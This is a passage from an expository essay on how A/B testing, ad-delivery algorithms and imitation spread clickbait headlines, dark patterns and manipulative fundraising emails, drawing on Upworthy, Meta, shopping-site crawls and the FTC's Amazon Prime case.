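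Braun and Schwartz encountered this in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads on Facebook for the City of Detroit. They targeted every ad to the same audience, people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Over three weeks, the ads reached 96,150 users. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw the domestic violence unit ads, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4 percent of those who saw patrol officer ads with a man in the foreground. The gap is small, but gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could check, and the algorithm also used information about users that Facebook did not share with them.

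Divergent delivery can make the weaker ad win. In an example, Braun and Schwartz imagine two types of user, Poets and Quants, and two ads, Words and Numbers. The table gives each ad's lift in arbitrary units, where lift is the extra response the ad produces compared with showing no ad.

| Ad | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants' share of the people shown the ad | Average lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
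| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words ad works better with both types of people, but the Numbers ad wins the test because the algorithm showed it mainly to Quants, who respond more strongly to either ad. The advertiser sees only the averages and cannot detect the reversal. In such a case the test has selected a pairing of message and audience, and the winning message might lose if the advertiser showed both ads to the same mix of people.

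Meta, which owns Facebook, has provided evidence on a much larger scale that its A/B tests deliver ads unevenly. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests and compared the audiences within each test on characteristics such as age and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize each user for targeting. In 22 percent of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The groups differed by that much in only 0.16 percent of comparisons in Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible for a campaign with a randomly chosen group who cannot see it.

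Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. They reason that an advertiser who plans to run the winning campaign on Meta will use the same targeting there, so the test gives a realistic forecast. They also found no imbalance in tests whose ads had identical settings for budget, placement and so on. However, only three tests in their main sample met all the conditions, and a search of two years of records found another 17. The two sides disagree less than this might suggest. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz say they object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments.

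Suppose the hypothetical shop advertises on such a platform, and one of its ads falsely claims that only two items remain. The algorithm might deliver that ad mostly to people who tend to buy in a hurry, because they respond to it. The ad could then win by reaching the people it misleads most easily, even though no one at the shop or the platform decided to target them. The Detroit and Meta studies did not examine whether this happens with misleading ads, but the targeting process they describe would allow it.

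### What the metric leaves out

An A/B test can only select for what it measures. *Introduction and Motivation* recommends a measure that a company can collect within a week or two and that also predicts its long-term success, and says that finding one is the hard part. For example, raising prices can increase profit for a while but drive customers away later. Bing counts how often people come back to search as well as revenue, because judging changes by revenue alone could lead it to fill its pages with ads.

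In an invented example, the shop shows two messages to 10,000 visitors each. The honest message leads to 500 purchases, and the false message, "Only 2 left", leads to 550, which is 10 percent more. Over the following year, 40 percent of the first group's buyers order once more, but only 24 percent of the second group's do, because some of them noticed that the item never sold out. The honest message has then produced 700 orders and the false one 682. If the shop stops counting after two weeks, it will keep the message that brings in fewer orders over the year.

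Waiting longer may not reveal the mistake. Once the shop shows the winning message to everyone, it no longer has a group of customers who have seen only the honest message. If repeat orders fall the next spring, the team could blame a competitor or the weather. To find the cause, the team would have to keep showing some visitors the honest message for months and accept fewer immediate sales from them.

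Some harms to customers do not appear in a shop's records. The shop can count returned goods and complaints, but a customer who regrets a purchase and keeps it looks the same in the data as a satisfied one. He may trust the shop less and still order from it because it is cheap or close by. More repeat orders therefore do not prove that customers are glad they bought, although a shop that counts them has at least some reason to drop messages that drive people away.

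Upworthy's tests recorded even less. For each package, the archive gives the number of people who received it and the number who clicked, so a click counted the same whether the reader loved the article or felt cheated by it.

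## Clickbait headlines as the best-documented case

One of the first successes of Upworthy's founders came from changing a video's caption. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) recount in *When curiosity gaps backfire* that the video, originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", drew 17 million views under the caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The new caption leaves out what happened, so a curious reader has to click to find out. Journalists call this a curiosity gap, and headlines that rely on it are the best-known kind of clickbait.

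Headlines are better documented than sales scripts. Upworthy's archive shows which variants readers clicked, and large collections of old news headlines show which forms later became common. The link between what readers clicked and what became common is harder to document.

### What made people click

Writers of sales manuals could explain winning headlines after the fact, but the team behind the Upworthy Research Archive made this hard for researchers to do. According to the archive's documentation, anyone may explore 4,873 of its 32,487 tests, but the team shares another 22,743 only with researchers whose analysis plans have passed peer review. These researchers must state what they expect to find before they see the data.

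A scholar discovered the faulty random assignment of 2013 after noticing that some packages had received suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. Matias, who helped build the archive, says his team's best guess at the cause is the cache fault. It would explain why the imbalances varied with the hour at which Upworthy had published the test, but the site's former engineers could not remember such a fault. In 2024 the team corrected its paper, marked the suspect 22 percent of tests and advised researchers not to use the affected months to study cause and effect. It also alerted the seven teams that had published causal findings from the archive. Those teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and as far as Matias knows, none of the findings changed materially.

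The finding about negative words comes from *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), the study that Price summarized. The researchers kept the 12,448 of the 22,743 reserved tests that compared different headlines for one story. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". Each negative word increased clicks by 2.3 percent, while each positive word reduced them by 1.0 percent. Words associated with sadness also increased clicks, words associated with joy or fear reduced them, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted that both fear and anger would attract readers, so they were wrong about two of the four emotions despite knowing the earlier research.

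In a published reply, Upworthy's later editors objected that a headline can contain negative words without being negative. One of their examples, "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong", contains both "haters" and "wrong". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) reproduced both of the original results in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, written for the Institute for Replication, which retests published research. They then replaced the dictionary counts with ratings from two language models, which judged headlines by their meaning. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive headlines no longer attracted fewer. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on counting negative words, but the finding about positive words does seem to depend on the method.

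The preprint *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* also examines words that refer to social groups. Across 43,932 Upworthy headlines, negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 percent and group language alone by 5.9 percent. Headlines with both gained 9.9 percent, close to the sum of the two. Negativity about out-groups, meaning groups other than one's own, raised clicks by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about in-groups.

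At Upworthy's average click-through rate, a 14.1 percent gain means only about two extra clicks per thousand viewers. Over thousands of tests, such a gain could still lead a publisher to publish more hostility toward other groups without anyone deciding to.

Upworthy had not moved far toward negativity. Positive words made up 2.83 percent of the words in its tested headlines and negative words 2.62 percent, even though the negative ones did better. Selection may have been too weak to change the balance, or the writers may have resisted it. The editors' reply supports the second explanation. They claimed that Upworthy always knew it could exploit people's "baser tendencies" for clicks and chose not to. If so, negativity is a poor example of an unforeseen effect, at least at Upworthy, though the editors admitted they were surprised about anger.

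### How much to leave out

Earlier experiments on curiosity headlines gave contradictory results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine comparisons between curiosity headlines and headlines that summarize the story. Readers significantly preferred the curiosity headline in two and the summary in three, and the other four showed no clear difference.

The researchers suspected that the result depends on how much a headline leaves out. In laboratory studies of trivia questions, people were most curious when they were about half sure of the answer. Readers have nothing left to find out if a headline gives away the whole story, and no reason to care if it says almost nothing.

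To measure how concrete each headline was, the researchers used a list of 40,000 English words and phrases that people had rated for concreteness, meaning how far a word refers to something that can be perceived. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. The researchers gave names of people, places and organizations a 5, then averaged the scores of the main words in each headline. When 176 people rated a sample of 320 headlines, their ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61, so the scores are a usable but rough measure.

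They then analyzed 8,977 tests in which the headlines varied but the image stayed the same. The effect of concreteness depended on the average score of the headlines in the test:

| Average concreteness of the test | Share of tests | Headline that tended to get more clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | The more concrete one |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No clear difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | The vaguer one |

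The differences were modest. In the vaguest tests, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91 percent for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a relatively vague one. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06 percent for the concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the vague one.

Each visitor saw only one of the headlines in a test, so a vague headline could not have won by standing out from more concrete ones. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias conclude that a moderate amount of information works best. Making a headline vaguer will gain clicks if a writer's drafts are all very concrete, but lose them if the drafts are already vague. Repeated selection for clicks should therefore make headlines vaguer only up to a point.

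A headline can use concrete words and still conceal what the story is about. "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" mentions a baby, which is concrete, but doesn't reveal what the video shows. The study measured how word choice affected clicks, which is only indirect evidence of how much concealment readers would tolerate.

A style's success can also depend on how common it is among the headlines people see. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The first site to use curiosity headlines may stand out, but the style loses this advantage once every site uses it. Readers who have been disappointed a few times may also learn to scroll past.

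In a hypothetical market, plain headlines always get clicks from 1.4 percent of readers. Curiosity headlines get clicks from 2 percent when hardly anyone else uses them, but that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points for every 10 percent of headlines that adopt the style. Writers who copy whichever style is currently doing better will keep switching to curiosity headlines until 60 percent of headlines use that style. Both kinds then get 1.4 percent, so nobody gains by switching. An A/B test run early in this process would correctly show a large advantage for the curiosity headline, but that advantage would disappear as other writers acted on similar results.

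Robertson and colleagues found that headlines published later in Upworthy's life got fewer clicks. By their estimate, the odds of a click fell by about 27 percent with each standard deviation in time, or roughly every eight months if the tests were evenly spread. They suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new to readers. Upworthy's editors agree that outlets of all kinds imitated the style until it lost its novelty around 2014. However, the site's audience may also have changed, and the estimate covers all of Upworthy's headlines, not just clickbait. Stronger evidence would show that curiosity headlines lost more clicks than plain ones over the same months.

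### Forty million headlines

If other publishers kept what worked and copied each other, ordinary news headlines should have come to resemble clickbait. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) looked for this change in about 40 million headlines. Some 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia over two decades, and the rest came from a wider collection of news sites that begins in 2010. The study compared them with Upworthy's headlines, as examples of clickbait, and with the titles of scientific papers, as examples of a very different style.

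Many features that earlier studies had linked to clickbait or higher click-through rates became more common. Headlines grew longer by about a quarter of a word per year. More contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why", and more were negative. Pronouns and question words can create a curiosity gap by referring to something that only the article explains, as in "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It".

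Positive headlines became less common, and so did headlines that consist only of a noun phrase, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". Noun phrases made up roughly half of The New York Times's headlines in 2000. Full-sentence headlines became more common in the four large outlets, but in the wider collection they increased until 2018 and then declined, possibly because the mix of sites had changed.

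Most of these trends appeared in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, in more and less reliable ones, and in different sections of The New York Times, so clickbait features were not confined to tabloids or entertainment pages.

Nickl and colleagues interpret the changes as cultural selection, a process that "requires no insight into its mechanisms". Some writers may learn from A/B tests which features attract readers. Others may imitate the headlines they see most often, which tend to be the ones that have already attracted attention. A feature copied this way can spread without writers or readers knowing why it works. No one would have designed this process, but the researchers assume it as a framework and do not observe it. Their data include how often each feature appeared, but not how many people clicked or which writers copied which headlines.

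A feature can become more common for other reasons, such as drift, in which people copy headlines without regard to their success and some features happen to spread. Nickl and colleagues think this unlikely because so many features associated with clicks increased together while news was moving online. Their argument is reasonable, but news outlets copy one another, so a trend shared by several outlets is weaker evidence than if each had changed independently.

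Headlines may also have grown longer because on the web they no longer had to fit a print column, and longer headlines have more room for verbs and pronouns. Nickl and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of length statistically, because adding a pronoun also makes a headline longer. Length cannot explain everything, though. Titles of scientific papers can be long and still contain almost no pronouns, and negativity in the news headlines did not seem to depend on length.

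Writers' habits could also produce a trend. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, though this did not affect the click-through rate. If most writers change headlines in the same way, a form can spread without attracting more readers. A later section covers this possibility, which is called cultural attraction.

To establish selection, researchers would need to link a tactic's success to its later use. They could, for example, check whether writers whose question headlines won tests went on to write more question headlines than writers whose question headlines lost. Luck in small tests would help, because a writer who copied a lucky winner would be responding to the result and not to a quality he had already recognized in the headline.

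### When Facebook changed the measure

Upworthy depended on Facebook, whose ranking software decided which posts people saw. In August 2014, El-Arini and Tang explained in Facebook's *News Feed FYI* that the company's software showed clickbait posts to more people, and higher in the feed, because they got many clicks. A headline that did well in Upworthy's own tests could therefore also gain a wider audience through Facebook's ranking.

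People's clicks did not match their stated preferences. In a Facebook survey, 80 percent of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook announced that its ranking would start to consider whether people stayed on an article or came straight back, and how many people liked, commented on or shared a post compared with how many clicked. A headline that drew clicks to a disappointing article would do worse than before.

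Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, reported that publishers were still relying on clickbait. A Facebook team had classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. The company then built a system, similar to an email spam filter, that identified phrases typical of clickbait and lowered the ranking of sites that used them consistently. Facebook was now deliberately selecting against a particular style, whereas its 2014 update had changed what counted as success and left publishers to adapt.

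According to the site's own figures in NPR's *Upworthy was one of the hottest sites ever* (2017), Upworthy's audience fell from a peak of 87 million monthly visitors to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November 2014. More than half of the loss therefore came before Facebook announced its August update. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* linked the early losses to a December 2013 change, when Facebook said it wanted to show more "high quality" content. Poynter (2014) thought the December drop looked less dramatic in a longer run of traffic data.

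Upworthy's co-founder Eli Pariser changed his explanation for the site's falling traffic. In 2014, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down*, he said the continuing decline was the company's own fault and partly its choice. In 2017, he told NPR that Facebook had largely wanted to promote its own content instead of other people's. Readers may also have been tiring of the style in the same months, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the decline Facebook caused.

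A different Facebook update provides better evidence that such changes matter. It demoted "engagement bait", posts that ask people to like, share or comment. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, found that recently established news sites lost visitors from Facebook relative to Twitter after the update. If people had just lost interest in these sites, visits from both platforms should have fallen. Chiou and Tucker also found some evidence that sites with more internet expertise recovered faster.

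Ingram reported in *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next* that by July 2015 rivals had copied the curiosity gap, Facebook had reduced its promotion of such stories, and Upworthy had turned to producing its own content. Upworthy's later editors say they no longer test several headlines for each story and instead rely on intuition, informed partly by what their predecessors learned from testing.

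### Whether the headlines kept their promises

In their reply, Upworthy's editors deny that its headlines were clickbait. They define genuine clickbait as a headline that promises something the story does not deliver, and say Upworthy never worked that way. They also argue that a headline cannot contain a whole story and that there is nothing wrong with making people click to read the rest. Pariser conceded more, telling NPR that some of the site's headlines were clickbait and that one of them was misleading: "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind."

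Others use the word "clickbait" more broadly. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training people to recognize clickbait, divides it into deceptive headlines, which misrepresent their stories, and honest ones that arouse curiosity. Facebook's classifiers likewise labeled headlines as clickbait if they withheld information or exaggerated.

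Upworthy's editors defend their headlines better against the charge of exaggeration than against the charge of withholding information. The Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) illustrates the difference with an Upworthy-style headline from an online generator, "What This Bullied Millennial Did Is Genius". The headline interests the reader in a person, which is respectful, according to the post. But it also conceals what the person did, which readers need to know to judge whether the story is worth their time. A dull but informative alternative would be "New Anti-Bullying Strategy: Gandhian Passive Resistance". Someone who clicks on the first headline may get the story it promised and still wish they had known the subject beforehand.

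A curiosity headline is fairly transparent compared with a false "Only 2 left" notice, because readers can see that the headline leaves something out, while the shop's customers do not know that the notice is false. Readers may still click because the curiosity is hard to resist or because they think the answer is worth a few seconds, and the archive does not record which.

Sharing gives some indication of what readers thought of an article after clicking. In NewsWhip's *Upworthy's Head of Data Talks about Going Viral*, Upworthy's head of data argued that no headline or image is good enough to make people share bad content. *Viral math* (2014), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, noted that people shared Upworthy's articles about ten times as often as any other publisher's. It attributed this partly to the site publishing only a couple of hundred articles a month and testing each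 one extensively.

Other evidence suggests that clickbait in general reduces sharing. In *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022) examined Twitter shares of 19,386 articles from 27 leading online publishers. Clickbait articles received far fewer shares on average, and the difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for the possibility that publishers use clickbait for particular kinds of article. They had predicted this result, reasoning that some readers recognize clickbait as an attempt to manipulate them, trust the publisher less and become less willing to share the article. Because the study compares different articles, it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Upworthy's randomized tests. *How Facebook clickbait draws users into engaging with posts* (2022) describes a study of 4,000 posts by news organizations, in which Anna-Katharina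 Jung and colleagues found that some clickbait techniques drew more reactions than others.

Clicks and shares can diverge even when nobody feels tricked. As Robertson and colleagues point out, reading is private, but people reveal something about themselves when they share. Someone may click on a story about a celebrity's divorce but not want his friends to know he read it. A publisher that chooses headlines by their clicks may therefore lose readers who would have come through shares of a less clickable headline.

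## How interface tricks and fundraising copy spread between organizations

Rival publishers could copy Upworthy's curiosity gap because its headlines were public. A shop's checkout page and a campaign's fundraising emails are nearly as easy to see, so a tactic that works for one organization can spread to hundreds of others. The people who copy it may not know where it came from or how it works.

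Many of these tactics are dark patterns, interface designs that benefit a service by leading users into choices they might not otherwise make. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things by mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern needs a designer who knows what it does. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) defines dark patterns as interfaces "whose designers knowingly confuse users", obstruct their real preferences or manipulate them. An interface that manipulates users without anyone having planned it would not meet this definition. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines dark patterns by their benefit to the service and their effect on users, so an unplanned one could still count.

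### Where dark patterns came from

Shops deceived customers long before the web. Some announced closing-down sales when they weren't closing, and car dealers advertised bargains they didn't intend to sell.

Psychologists unintentionally contributed by studying predictable errors of judgment from the 1970s onward. In one experiment, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for a bottle of wine, and then gave the most they would pay. Their answers to the last question varied about threefold with the arbitrary number. Businesses have used such findings for their own benefit. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* that governments and employers should use them to help people, for example by choosing good defaults, since most people leave a default alone.

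Dark patterns also grew out of "growth hacking", which combines design, programming and marketing to win users quickly. In 1996 the email service Hotmail added a line to every outgoing message, inviting the recipient to open a free account. Later, growth hackers got into users' address books, often by deception, and sent invitations that seemed to come from the users. Once a service had few new users left to win, they used similar methods to get more money from existing ones.

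A/B testing supplied details that psychological theory could not. A designer can expect from theory that a deadline will hurry people, but he can't work out from it how long a fake countdown should run to make customers hurry without panicking. He can test several lengths and keep the one that works best. He knows that he is deceiving people and uses the test to do it better.

Testing can also produce a dark pattern that nobody wants. Suppose a search engine tries a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements, and more people click on them. The company sees the higher click-through rate at once and keeps the small label. But it can't tell from that rate that some people mistook the advertisements for ordinary search results, or that they may trust the search engine less when they find out. If the team shrank the label only to tidy the page, no one planned the confusion. Google once changed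 its labels so that advertisements were harder to distinguish from other results, then withdrew the change after a backlash. It isn't clear from the episode whether anyone at Google had expected people to be confused.

### How a trick gets from one organization to another

The simplest way for a tactic to spread is for one organization to imitate a competitor's page. A page that stays up is weaker evidence of success than the long-running advertisements Hopkins told his readers to study, because it costs almost nothing to keep. The competitor may also be in the middle of an A/B test and showing half of its visitors a version that is about to lose, so someone who visits once may copy that version.

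Employees who change jobs can bring better information, including test results that their old employer never published. But if they remember only that countdown timers "worked", and not how large the test was or what the shop was selling, their new employer gets a rule it has no way to check.

Neither kind of copying leaves much trace on the finished page. Mathur and colleagues did find two websites with the same customer testimonials under different customers' names, but the two sites may have had the same owner.

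Templates and plug-ins make copying more exact. A shopkeeper on an e-commerce platform such as Shopify can install a plug-in, often made by another company, that adds a countdown timer or a notice such as "35 people added this item to cart". The shopkeeper doesn't have to write the words or know why they should increase sales. One vendor can put the same tactic on hundreds of sites.

### What a crawl of 11,000 shops found

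Mathur and colleagues measured how common dark patterns were on shopping websites. They used software to pick out 19,455 English-language shopping sites from a list of 361,102 popular sites. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, then found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these shopping sites. A second crawler chose a size or color, put the item in the cart and went to the checkout as a customer would, saving text and screenshots on the way. Software sorted about 1.3 million distinct pieces of text into 10,277 groups of similar wording. The researchers looked through the groups and visited the sites where suspicious wording appeared.

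"Dark Patterns at Scale", a crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or about 11 percent. Popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns. These tactics may help shops grow, or large shops may do more testing and buy more marketing tools, but a single crawl isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The true number of dark patterns was probably higher, because the method relied on text and missed most tricks of color and layout. The crawler that imitated a customer also reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 product pages in a trial. However, the total includes messages that may have been true, because a notice that only two items were left counted as a dark pattern even if it was accurate.

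To find false notices, the researchers returned every four hours for five days to sites with changing displays. They counted a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or if the offer continued after the timer ran out. For the other notices, they examined how the website produced the numbers and names.

| Type of notice | Instances | Websites | Instances found to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
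| Low stock | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Other customers' activity | 313 | 264 | 29 |

Two-fifths of the timers were false. The figure for low-stock notices may understate how many were false, because the researchers set aside sites whose stock numbers stayed the same between visits. They would have missed the hypothetical shop's unchanging "Only 2 left". They also ignored activity notices that a site generated on its own server, because they could not inspect the code there.

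Of the 17 sites with false stock numbers, 16 lowered the number on a fixed schedule and one picked it at random. Whoever wrote the code meant it to show a number unrelated to the actual stock, whether or not the shop's owner knew.

### Vendors of ready-made notices

Mathur and colleagues traced the activity notices to 22 outside suppliers. The suppliers' code appeared on 1,066 of the shopping sites, about 9 percent, and on 7,769 home pages among the million most popular websites of all kinds. The largest supplier, Beeketing, had code on 406 of the shopping sites.

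The share of the 1,818 dark patterns that came from vendors is unclear from these figures. Many vendors also sold other services, and the crawler found activity notices on only 264 sites, so it found none on most of the shops with a vendor's code. The false stock numbers are easier to trace, and eight of the 17 sites used outside code to generate them.

Twelve of the 22 suppliers also offered other dark patterns, mostly messages about urgency or scarcity, so a shop that wanted one tactic could easily pick up several. Some suppliers openly advertised deception. Boost had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders, and another plug-in promised to "create fake orders of the selected products". Beeketing's Sales Pop let shops enter invented sales, and Shopify temporarily removed it during a crackdown on deceptive practices.

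A shopkeeper who typed in fake sales knew that the notices were false, but one who installed a countdown timer and kept its default settings might not have known that it restarted when it ran out. A vendor can therefore plan a tactic that the shop using it doesn't foresee.

Vendors have to persuade shopkeepers, who may be wrong about what affects their customers. Three suppliers, Fomo, Proof and Boost, used activity notices on their own websites to sell their products. A plug-in could spread because it impressed shopkeepers, even if it did little for their sales. The crawl does not show whether shops kept a plug-in when sales rose and removed it when they didn't.

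### How much dark patterns change what people accept

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns by offering people a data-protection and identity-theft plan. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants thought they would be spending their own money, but nobody paid anything and the researchers told them the truth afterwards. Strahilevitz presented the results in 2022 slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency.

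In the control group, 11 percent of people accepted the plan. Mild dark patterns raised acceptance to 26 percent and aggressive ones to 42 percent. When the researchers counted everyone who abandoned the experiment as having refused, the rates were 11, 25 and 37 percent. The drop from 42 to 37 implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version, while few left the mild one. In a real shop some of those people might never return, but the aggressive version would still win by a wide margin in a test that counted only sign-ups.

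A test with a little over a hundred people per version would usually detect a rise in acceptance from 11 to 25 percent, whereas detecting the effect of one negative word in an Upworthy headline would have required about two million. Even a small business could discover a tactic with the larger effect by itself, and it would have less excuse for not asking why acceptance had more than doubled.

Less educated Americans were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns, which the slides describe as an equity issue. A seller who looks only at total sign-ups won't notice the difference. He may keep a design that works mainly on people who find the offer hard to understand, and believe he has found a more attractive way to present it.

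### Fundraising emails

Political campaigns also test their messages. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analyzes more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. The researchers measured six tactics for getting people to open an email.

Three of the tactics deceive people by changing how an email appears in the inbox. For example, a sender can format the "from" field so that a message looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used such tactics 5 percent of the time. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or pressure the recipient without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used these 37 percent of the time. The body of the email may contain further deception, such as a misleading promise that someone will match the recipient's donation.

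Senders may use the openly deceptive tactics less often because they have scruples, because they fear complaints, or because those tactics bring in less money. How often a tactic appears does not show which reason applies.

The researchers found evidence of A/B testing by collecting emails at different locations in the United States. An inbox normally receives only one version of a message, so they could not have detected the other versions from a single inbox. They could tell that senders tested these tactics, but not how many other recipients opened each version, so they could not determine how strongly the results shaped later emails.

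Blue State, a fundraising agency, said that many campaign emails from that election cycle looked similar. Campaigns can easily copy one another, since anyone can join a rival's mailing list. But they could also have reached the same style through separate tests or by hiring the same consultants. The 2023 study also found that some senders shared recipients' addresses with other senders, violating their own privacy policies. Organizations that share addresses might also share advice, though the emails cannot show whether they do.

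The agency Blue State wrote that manipulation in email subject lines, including false "re:" and "fwd:" prefixes, is often "by design." It works in the same trade and should know, although it also has an interest in looking better than its competitors. Its judgment is easy to believe in the case of a false "re:", because the person who types it knows that there was no earlier message, and the prefix has no obvious purpose except to mislead.

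### What people at Amazon knew

Outsiders rarely see what a company's staff said about a design, but a lawsuit filed in 2023 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made some of Amazon's internal discussions public. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their consent and had knowingly made it hard for them to cancel.

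According to Fortune (2025), the Federal Trade Commission objected to Amazon checkout buttons that completed a purchase without making clear that they also signed the customer up for Prime. To cancel, members had to click through several pages of options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the ten-year Trojan War, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed how long it was.

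The FTC also quoted comments from Amazon documents that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that leading people to unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". The law firm Willkie (2025) notes the FTC's allegation that internal documents frequently referred to "accidental" sign-ups. The customers had not meant to join, but a company that often discusses accidental sign-ups and keeps the page that causes them can no longer claim that it didn't foresee them.

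Amazon had argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers. It settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had been affected. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying that Amazon and its executives "have always followed the law". Because the trial ended early, it never established what the executives had known. The FTC, which brought the case, also chose which remarks to quote, and a few phrases cannot show how widely the staff shared those worries.

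Amazon's appeal to industry standards is a weak defense if companies copy one another's designs, because a confusing sign-up page could become standard without anyone checking whether customers understood it. The settlement forbids a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Mathur and colleagues had already found similar wording, which makes refusal sound foolish or shameful, on 164 shopping sites. One example is "No thanks, I like paying full price". Some of the people who used these lines may have copied them without much thought, but the purpose of the wording is hard to miss.

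If the FTC had not sued, the public would probably never have seen the remarks about Prime. Other companies' tactics may look unplanned only because nobody has obtained their documents, or because the staff never wrote down their doubts.

### Which of these tactics were designerless

The invented customers, scheduled stock numbers and false reply prefixes were deliberate falsehoods, but people can copy them without knowing that. A shopkeeper who does so may sincerely say that he never planned to mislead anyone, but that doesn't mean nobody did.

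If the quoted remarks are typical of what Amazon staff knew, they at least foresaw the manipulative effect of the Prime enrollment pages. The FTC went further and alleged that Amazon designed its cancellation process to keep people from leaving, which, if true, means that tactic was planned.

A campaign writer who drafts sensational subject lines knows that he is trying to arouse curiosity or alarm. He may not know which draft will most distort readers' judgment, or why one draft beat the others in an A/B test. Because the test can select the exact wording, it can make a planned tactic more manipulative than the writer expected.

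The smaller "Sponsored" label is the best candidate for a manipulative tactic that no one foresaw, because it contains no false statement and a designer could have an innocent reason for trying it.

None of these cases clearly reaches the automated grade. Qubit, one of the 22 suppliers, advertised notices tailored to each shopper's preferences and background, but people had still decided to use them. A search engine would reach that grade if it let a bandit algorithm set the size of the label. The algorithm could then settle on the smallest size because people overlooked the label.

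## Why competition can favor manipulation that no firm intends

A search engine with a small "Sponsored" label may earn more from each search than a rival with a clearer one. It can spend the difference on attracting users, and the rival may then shrink its own label to keep up. Confusing labels could spread through the market this way even if neither company meant to confuse anyone. The legal scholars Hanson and Kysar argued in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999) that competition makes such outcomes inevitable.

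### From biased customers to manipulative markets

Hanson and Kysar were writing about the law on dangerous products, where scholars disagreed over whether customers overestimate or underestimate risks. They thought psychology could not settle the matter, because different biases push people in different directions and nobody can tell in advance which will prevail. They also thought it hardly mattered. Sellers control how customers see a product, so they can bring out the biases that help sales and leave the others alone. Their argument has four steps:

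1. Customers make predictable errors of judgment.
2. Some ways of presenting, pricing or advertising a product exploit those errors.
3. Firms that sell in these ways earn more.
4. Other firms copy them, or lose business and eventually fail.

They cite an experiment with microwave ovens that illustrates the first two steps. When people chose between a cheap Emerson and a medium-priced Panasonic, 43 percent took the Panasonic. When the experimenters added an expensive Panasonic, 60 percent took the medium-priced one. A shopkeeper who stocked the expensive oven just to fill a shelf might therefore sell more of the medium-priced ones. Restaurateurs have similar folk wisdom, that every dessert menu should include one wildly indulgent item to make the others look moderate.

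Hanson and Kysar call any use of cognitive biases to influence perceptions and behavior manipulative, though many people wouldn't apply the word to an extra oven. They include free samples and money-back guarantees because people tend to value a thing more once they have it at home. But a free trial can also help a customer find out whether he likes the product, so even if competition spreads everything on their list, some of it may not distort anyone's judgment.

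They claim that, "whether by design or not", the market will end up with only firms that exploit customers' biases. Sellers can trigger a bias by accident, as people with the opposite aim have done. Researchers studying health warnings found that showing people an example of someone at very high risk made them more optimistic about their own chances, because they compared themselves with that person and felt safe. A manufacturer who produced this effect by accident would see only better sales and would have no commercial reason to stop.

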